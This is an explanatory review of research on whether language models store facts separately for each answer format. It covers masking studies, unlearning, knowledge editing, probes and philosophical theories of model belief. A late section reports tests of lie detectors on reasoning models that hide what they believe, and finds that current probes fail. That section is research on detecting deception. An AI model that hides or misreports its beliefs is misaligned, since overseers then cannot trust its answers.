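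Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the parts of the model used for several formats. That is plausible, because a model reasoning about a multiple-choice question states the relevant facts in sentences, much as it would in free response. But the switched-off parts stay off for every token of the reasoning, so the damage has more chances to affect the answer.

### Could a shared store produce the same results?

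Elhelo and colleagues argue against the idea that a model stores a fact once and reads it out differently in each format. On that account, switching off the store should impair recall of the fact in every format, and switching off the readout for one format should impair recall of every fact in that format. Neither happened. They argue that any remaining readout must be specific to both the fact and the format, and would itself be a way of storing the fact.

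This reply rules out storing the fact in one piece, but not spreading it over several parts that formats weigh differently. In a made-up example, a model stores "France–Paris" in two parts, A and B. The model adds the contributions of A and B in both formats, and answers correctly if the total is at least 2.

| | Free response | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of part A | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution of part B | 1 | 3 |
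| Both parts | 4 (right) | 4 (right) |
| Part A switched off | 1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
| Part B switched off | 3 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Only part A restored | 3 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Only part B restored | 1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |

A search would select part A for free response and part B for multiple choice, and each would pass the tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Changing either part would not affect other capitals, because they have their own parts. Yet both formats use both parts, and the readout weights depend only on the format, not on the country.

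Such a store could also produce the other results. A fact would reach the required total at different times in different formats, so it would not appear in all of them at once. A fact with a strong part A would do relatively well in free response, which would produce an interaction between fact and format. If multiple choice needed a total of only 1, a mask would have to remove both parts to make the model fail. This would also harm free response, so choice formats would be harder to isolate. Reasoning could help by letting the model read the same parts with another format's weights.

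The two possibilities would give different totals. Switching off part A lowers the total for multiple choice from 4 to 3, while switching off a truly separate store would leave it at 4. Elhelo and colleagues report accuracy, which is the same in both cases. Measuring how far the right answer is ahead of the other answers could distinguish the two possibilities.

The search also favours separate parts, because training penalises a mask for selecting anything that another format needs. The researchers point out that the masks work on wordings and facts that the search did not use. This shows that the selected parts are real, but not how much the formats share, because the search avoids shared parts. The small overlap between masks doesn't show how much they share either, because the penalty still applied when the researchers allowed masks to overlap.

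Two further searches would help answer this question. The first would look for parts of the model needed to recall a fact in every format. The second would look for parts needed for only one wording within a single format. If the second search succeeded as often as the search for format-specific parts, the separation would not be particular to formats.

Switching off a neuron can also worsen an answer without removing a fact, because later layers receive input that rarely occurs in normal use. Results for other facts stayed stable, so general disruption is unlikely, but the neuron might have been passing the fact along rather than storing it.

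Elhelo and colleagues trained masks only for facts that the model got right in every format, at least 75 or 85 percent of the time depending on the format. In the three main models, they trained masks for 17 to 51 facts of each kind, in some cases a random sample of those that qualified. Training text probably states such facts in many ways, giving a model many chances to store them more than once, so rarer facts might show less separation. They acknowledge that their findings mainly describe well-known facts. They also say that they have not counted how many sets of parts hold a fact, and that a set that is enough to restore an answer may not hold the whole fact. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply.

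### Removing a fact in one format

Another way to test whether a model stores a fact separately for each format is to change the fact in one format and check whether it also changes in the others. Unlike the masks, most such changes are not designed to keep answers in the other formats the same. Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model.

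In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tried to remove models' knowledge of 200 famous people. The table shows how much three methods lowered the probability that Llama-3-8B gave to right answers, relative to its original value.

| Method | Free response | Filling a blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse questions about the person | 58% | 34% | 6% |
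| Train the model to make text about the person less likely | 42% | 49% | 20% |
| Edit one layer so that the person's name brings up someone else | 71% | 60% | 25% |

The first method used question–answer pairs, and its effect weakened as the test moved away from that format. The probability of right answers about other people also fell by 48 percent, so the model seems to have learned mainly to refuse open questions, and the result reveals little about where the facts are stored. In multiple choice, the right letter's probability shouldn't fall below chance, so even complete unlearning would lower it by only about 65 percent if there were four options. The first two methods lowered it by far less.

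Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote several questions about each scientific claim, including multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions, and split them into two sets. They trained OLMo-3-7B to forget the answers to one set of computer science questions. Its accuracy on that set fell from 94 to 58 percent, but its accuracy on the other set, about the same claims, fell only from 89 to 88 percent. In some other runs, forgetting spread between the sets, but the model also lost unrelated knowledge. One such run on medical claims lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU from 65 to 47 percent. The two sets may differ in wording as well as format, so these results don't isolate the effect of format.

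Models can also still reveal facts after unlearning when the questions are less direct. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that after several unlearning methods, testers could recover facts more easily with questions requiring several steps than with direct ones. Results depend on how answers are scored, too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that a little further training after unlearning restored multiple-choice accuracy much more when the researchers scored the letters than when they scored the text of the options.

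If a model still answers a question correctly in multiple choice after unlearning, it could be storing the fact separately for that format. It could also be storing the fact once, and unlearning may have changed only how the model retrieves it in free response.

### Changing the lookup or the readout

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared these possibilities by changing different parts of a model. They taught three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that certain athletes played a different sport, using only prompts of the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". In one version, they changed only the MLP layers that look up information about the athlete. In another, they changed the parts with the largest measured effect on the output, which often read out the answer. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the same athletes.

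Changing the lookup layers made the models choose the new sport in multiple choice over 40 percentage points more often than changing other parts did. The old answers were also harder to recover. After the researchers retrained the models on the original sports of half of the athletes, the models recovered only about 20 percent of the forgotten answers for the other half, compared with up to 63 percent when the researchers had changed the parts chosen for their effect on the output. After changes to those parts, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost every time.

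The best evidence for a shared store is that a change in one format carried over to another without any training in the second. This evidence covers few kinds of answer, although the results were similar on a broader set of facts. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf, most choices of which parts of the model to change worked about equally well.

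Guo and colleagues' result is consistent with the masks. They retrained whole layers, while Elhelo and colleagues selected individual neurons and heads. If free response and multiple choice relied on different neurons in the same layers, retraining those layers would change both.

Formats also seem to share the step in which the model recognises the subject. Ye and colleagues' most effective method, which makes the model associate the name Stephen King with Donald Trump, lowered the probability of correct answers in every format they tested. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or thing, including different forms of its name. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts about that subject, though the effect was weaker in other model families. However, formats could share this step and still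 store each fact separately.

### Learning a fact in one format

New facts often stay tied to the form in which a model learned them. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) trained new facts into a 27-billion-parameter model using a plain question-and-answer layout. The model answered 78 percent of reworded questions correctly in that layout, but only 30 percent in the standard chat layout, which adds markers around the user's message. The questions were open-ended in both layouts, so the difference came from the layout alone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that training on varied statements and questions about a fact, instead of repeating one sentence, narrowed the gap between reciting the fact and using it to 3 or 4 points.

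Jang and colleagues show that a gap like this doesn't require separate records. Their model trained only on statements could not give the invented capitals after "- Capital of X:". They measured how activations differ between "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", which contain nothing about capitals. Adding this difference to the activations just before the answer raised accuracy on the capital prompt from 0 to 92 percent. The same adjustment worked for most capitals, so the model lacked a general way of answering that prompt, not the facts themselves.

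Jang and colleagues also removed the gap during learning. They made the same kind of adjustment while a model learned new capitals from ordinary statements, then tested the model without the adjustment. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4 to 94.3 percent, although the model had never seen a capital in that form. Their models were small and the facts were invented. Larger models may need less adjustment, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the list prompt 60 percent of the time without any.

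In the masks experiment, by contrast, the parts that mattered were specific to both a fact and a format. Both results could be true, because Jang and colleagues studied facts that a model had been trained on in one form, while Elhelo and colleagues studied facts that models had probably been trained on in many.

Natural errors also suggest some sharing between formats. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models 2,256 factual questions. Three of the models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, picked the right option in multiple choice for 52 to 60 percent of the questions they had answered wrongly in free response. A multiple-choice answer counted as right only if the model chose correctly in at least three of four option orders. Rana also averaged each model's activations over the free-response questions that it gave the same answer to, such as Argentina, to find the typical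 activations for that answer.

When a model answered an open question wrongly but could pick the right answer from a list, its activations during the open question were closer to those for the right answer than when it failed in both formats. This closeness separated the two kinds of error with a score of 0.75 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. The open question lists no options, so the model had some information about the right answer even though it gave a wrong one, as graded access predicts. Two separate stores could produce the same pattern if models learn more about well-known subjects in both.

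## Does any format reveal what the model really believes?

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia but, in a separate conversation, replies "true" to "Sydney is the capital of Australia". It matters in practice which answer shows what the model believes. For example, a model lies only if it says something it believes to be false, so a test for lying must first establish what the model believes.

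### The argument for trusting one format

Testers often pick one format and treat its answers as the model's beliefs. This makes sense if three things are true:

1. The model has a single belief about the question.
2. Each format reports that belief with some error.
3. One format has less error than the others.

A tester who trusted free response would conclude that the model believes Canberra is the capital and misreported that belief when it accepted Sydney, while one who trusted verification would conclude that it believes Sydney is the capital and named Canberra by mistake.

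Researchers who use the idea of a single belief don't always claim that models have one. Rodriguez and colleagues read the probability of "yes" as a model's belief that an answer is correct, but they add that language models have no internally consistent belief about the answers to a question. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a consistent picture of the world as a goal for training. They propose scoring related answers together, with 0 for a consistent set and −1 for a contradictory one, and training the model to raise its average score. Developers would have to combine this with ordinary training, because a model could avoid contradictions by giving only vague answers. Pres and colleagues concede that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty, so a model trained this way could give consistent answers in every format and still misreport its beliefs.

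It may also be unclear whose belief a format reveals. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory that pretraining teaches a model to adopt many personas, or characters, and that later training selects one, the helpful assistant, with its own beliefs and values. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the trained model, the model in one conversation, and the model in one persona. If a plain question brings out a knowledgeable assistant and a true-or-false quiz brings out a careless pupil, both answers about Australia could be accurate reports of different personas' beliefs.

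An answer reports a belief only if the model had the belief before it answered and the belief produced the answer. The small models that accepted a wrong sum because the same number appeared twice in the prompt did not use a belief about the sum to reach that verdict, so they were not misreporting one.

Testers also can't easily tell which format has the least error. A format that produces more correct answers isn't necessarily a better guide to belief. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" is incorrect but accurately reflects that belief. Testers can instead check how well each format predicts the answers in the others, as Smolin and Wilder did, but even a format that predicts well reveals a belief only if the model has one.

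Even if one format were the most reliable, the others would still be useful. Suppose two formats measure the log-odds of a belief with independent errors whose standard deviations are 1 and 2. If we average them with a weight of 80 percent on the better format and 20 percent on the worse one, the error has a standard deviation of √(0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 2²), or about 0.89, compared with 1 for the better format alone.

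### Five candidates

Free response is the closest format to how people use models, so it is the best guide to the answers they will get. But, as with helium and krypton, a model's answers also reflect which right answers are common. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about what a perfect generator would do when a question has several right answers. Some think it should give each one equally often, and others think it should match how often each appears in text. This matters less for Australia's capital, which has one right answer. But when a model answers Canberra, free response doesn't show whether it would also accept Sydney.

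Verification gives a verdict on a claim, but many models lean towards "yes", and the question itself can influence the verdict. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model can base its reply on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so even a clever prompt can't separate what the model really thinks from its response to the conversation. Economists have raised the same doubt about experiments in which people choose differently when the wording changes, since participants may treat the wording as information. A model may similarly treat a proposed answer as evidence, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the lottery numbers.

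A stated probability can show how sure a model is, but models' probabilities are often incoherent. Economists can give people a reason to report probabilities honestly by paying them according to their accuracy. One such scheme, based on the Brier score, pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where x is the probability the person states. Someone who is 73 percent sure expects to earn about 80 cents by saying so and about 75 cents by saying 95 percent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

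Developers can build a similar reward into training. Pres and colleagues describe a version that compares the probability a model states for its answer to a question with how often it answers that question correctly over many attempts. This requires an answer key, and it teaches the model to predict its own success rate. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and so always answers "Sydney", would learn to state a probability near zero for that answer.

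Smolin and Wilder's results support using stated probabilities as a measure of belief for strong models, because one number predicts most of these models' other answers. They also estimated the probability at which each model switches from one decision to the other. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compared in detail, switched close to the threshold in its instructions. Weaker models switched further from the threshold, and the wording of the choice affected where they switched. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. When a weaker model says 70 percent, the number is therefore better evidence of which answer it favors than of how strongly it favors it.

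Probes read a model's activations, so they avoid distortions introduced when the model turns a judgement into words. But most probes must be trained on examples with known answers, and a probe can learn to detect something other than belief.

Reasoning before answering usually makes a model's answers more accurate, but it may create a view instead of reporting one the model already had. This is most likely for forecasts and judgements, where different pieces of reasoning led the same model to different probabilities. For a fact such as a country's capital, reasoning may just help the model retrieve what it has stored. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to tell which happened, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Pres and colleagues describe a way to test whether it does. If a model writes that it recommends a kidney test because of the patient's age, a tester can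 change the age and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same when the stated reason implies it should change, the reasoning didn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. They argue that a model's behaviour is weak evidence because it consists almost entirely of text, although this argument is weaker now that models increasingly act on people's behalf. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a state that marks a sentence as true or false and influences what the model writes. They propose four standards for calling such a state a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

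| Standard | What it requires | How to apply it to the Canberra example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer | Check that it marks other well-known capitals correctly |
| Coherence | The state obeys logic and probability, and doesn't change with wording | Check that it doesn't mark both Canberra and Sydney as the capital |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works across subjects | Check that the method also works across formats |
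| Use | The model uses the state to decide what to write | Change the state and see whether the answers change in every format |

Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why models do so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, rather than monetary policy. Likewise, a tester should check a method on facts that the model gets right in every format before using it on facts where the model's answers differ between formats.

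Coherence is a requirement on the model's internal state, so contradictory answers don't necessarily violate it. If the state represents Canberra as the capital during both conversations, and the model errs only in turning its judgement into the word "true", then the model believes that Canberra is the capital. If the state represents Sydney as the capital during the true-or-false question, the state is not coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein would see less reason to call it a belief.

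They define uniformity for subjects, such as cities and numbers, but the same requirement makes sense for formats. They cite some evidence against uniformity even within one subject. In an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, the direction that separated true from false statements seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities, though better methods might still find a consistent pattern. A model that stores a fact separately for each format could also meet this standard, as long as it marks sentences as true or false in the same way in every format.

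The most informative standard for comparing formats is use, meaning whether the model relies on an internal state to produce its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that state. Researchers could similarly push the state for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" towards false, then ask for the capital in every format. If only the true-or-false verdict changed, the state would be the basis for verdicts and not a belief behind all the answers. Marks and Tegmark did change the states they found, but as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, they tested the effect only on the model's true-or-false judgements.

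The standards describe beliefs at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs must be over time, but they note that a model normally starts each conversation in the same state. A model that gives contradictory answers in separate conversations therefore hasn't changed its mind between them. If it contradicts itself within a single conversation, it might have changed its mind, perhaps because the user insisted that the answer was Sydney.

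### Why a probe may not read beliefs

The two philosophers' doubts about probes come from their earlier experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on subjects left out of training. A probe on the model's last layer classified 82.6 percent of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 52.6 percent.

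The probe had evidently learned something that matched truth in its training data but not beyond it. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would be hard to tell apart from truth, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being either true or widely believed. For example, many people think Sydney is Australia's capital, so a probe that detects widely believed statements might label that claim true even if the model doesn't believe it. Better training data can rule out some of these properties, but researchers can train only on statements they know to be true or false.

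They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. The probes met these conditions but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time, and the lowest possible score is 50. On the last layer, the probe gave positive statements an average probability of 96.8 percent and negated ones 3.5 percent, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Stricter coherence conditions would not fix this, because many properties besides truth also meet them. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

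Even an accurate probe may not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong. If the uncle says a price will rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he buys shares according to his own beliefs. A probe can likewise find the right answer using a model's information without showing what the model believes. In *Inside-Out*, the probe ranked Volvo Buses first when the model answered BMW. The model had information that pointed to the right answer, but whether it believed that answer depends on whether it used the information.

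LLaMA-30B dates from 2023, but lie detectors tested on newer models have similar problems. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a test with 13 reasoning models that hide what they believe. Their written reasoning reveals those beliefs, so the detectors' results can be checked against it. The four detectors were two probes, one based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning. In an easier test, where prompts led 31 open models to lie, all four had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82 percent, partly because the test favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

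### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Some philosophers think of a belief as a set of dispositions rather than a hidden state that a person's answers reveal. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. For example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will say so when asked, go to the fridge to get one, and infer that a friend in the kitchen is near the beer.

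A person can have some of these dispositions and lack others. In *In-Between Believing*, Schwitzgebel (2001) argues that such cases are common, and that in them it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. One of his examples is a person who, over a lifetime, gradually loses the ability to recall and recognise someone's name. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he applies the idea to people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if they were not.

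The model that names Canberra and accepts Sydney fits this description well, because it has some but not all of the dispositions of something that believes Canberra is the capital. On this view, no format reveals the belief better than the others, because each answer is part of what the belief consists in. If beliefs are instead stored representations, the model could believe both claims and use one or the other depending on the question. A dispositional theory rules this out, because nothing can be disposed both to reject Sydney and to accept it in response to the same question.

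Critics reply that degrees of belief can describe these cases, since a model that is 70 percent sure that Canberra is the capital would give mixed answers. But that model should be unsure in every format, whereas this one could name Canberra every time and still say "yes" every time it is asked whether Sydney is the capital. A single degree of belief could produce that pattern only together with something else, such as a strong tendency to say "yes". A tester could check for that tendency by asking the same yes-or-no question about Melbourne and Perth.

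How a model is disposed to act may matter more than how it answers quiz questions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of this idea, in which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A model that could book flights might reveal more about its beliefs by buying a ticket to Canberra to visit the Australian parliament than by saying whether Sydney is the capital. *AI Wellbeing* argues that on almost all the theories it considers, AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

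In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and possible behaviour and conscious experience, not on internal architecture. If so, whether a model stores a fact once or separately for each format has no direct bearing on what it believes. Two models that would give the same answers in every situation would have the same beliefs, at least if neither is conscious. He suggests the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness.

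### Belief as a useful prediction

On a related view, which philosophers call interpretationism, a system has beliefs if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder designed their experiments to test whether models meet a condition like this. Besides predicting answers to kinds of question they had already studied, they fitted their method on two ways of describing a decision and predicted choices under a third. They also fitted it on two subjects and predicted choices in another. For the most capable models, the inferred beliefs separated "yes" from "no" decisions almost perfectly, even when both the description and the subject were new.

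Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, at least for decisions like these, but acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. In their experiments, the prompt described the case. For a fact recalled from memory, an interpretationist would ask which assumption about the model's belief best predicts its other answers. If the model answers Canberra when asked where Australia's parliament sits, and accepts Sydney as the capital only in true-or-false questions, assuming it believes the capital is Canberra predicts most of its answers. If half of its answers point to Sydney, assuming it believes either city is the capital predicts them poorly.

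### Belief relative to a question

Another option is to treat a model's beliefs as relative to the question it is asked. The model would then believe that Canberra is the capital relative to "What is the capital of Australia?" and that Sydney is the capital relative to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?". These beliefs would not contradict each other, so there would be no need to privilege one format. This view fits Levinstein and Herrmann's point that nobody can question a model outside a context.

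This approach is informative only if "the same question" covers more than one prompt. If every change of wording made a new question, a list of the model's beliefs would only record its answers and would predict nothing. It is reasonable to treat two prompts as different questions only when the model's answers to them differ more than its answers to paraphrases do. By that standard, a model might have one belief about Australia's capital across all formats, but two beliefs about the capital of a less familiar country, depending on the format.

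### The view that models have no beliefs

Some researchers think the concept of belief does not apply to language models at all. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two versions of this view. Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Shanahan argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which others. It may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knows" where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. On this view, the model that names Canberra and accepts Sydney does not hold contradictory beliefs, because "Canberra" is a likely continuation of one text and "true" is a likely continuation of another.

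Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves the goal. An investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text. They don't claim that this must happen, since tracking the truth sometimes brings no advantage, and they consider the question largely empirical.

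Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, answer another objection, that models rely on memorised text and shallow shortcuts instead of representing the world. Contradictions between formats can support this objection, since a model could accept Sydney as Australia's capital simply because the words "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together. But unrelated shortcuts would be a poor explanation for the choices of the strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested, which were predictable even when a prompt described the decision in a new way.

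*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a position between these views. It argues that people's habit of describing models as knowing or believing things is a reasonable starting point that evidence can overturn, but that consciousness calls for more caution. Answers in different formats could provide that evidence for some facts and not others. For example, a model might give Paris as the capital of France in every format, but name Canberra as the capital of Australia in one format and accept Sydney in another. That would be a reason to stop saying the model knows or believes that Canberra is the capital, though people could still say it knows the capital of France.
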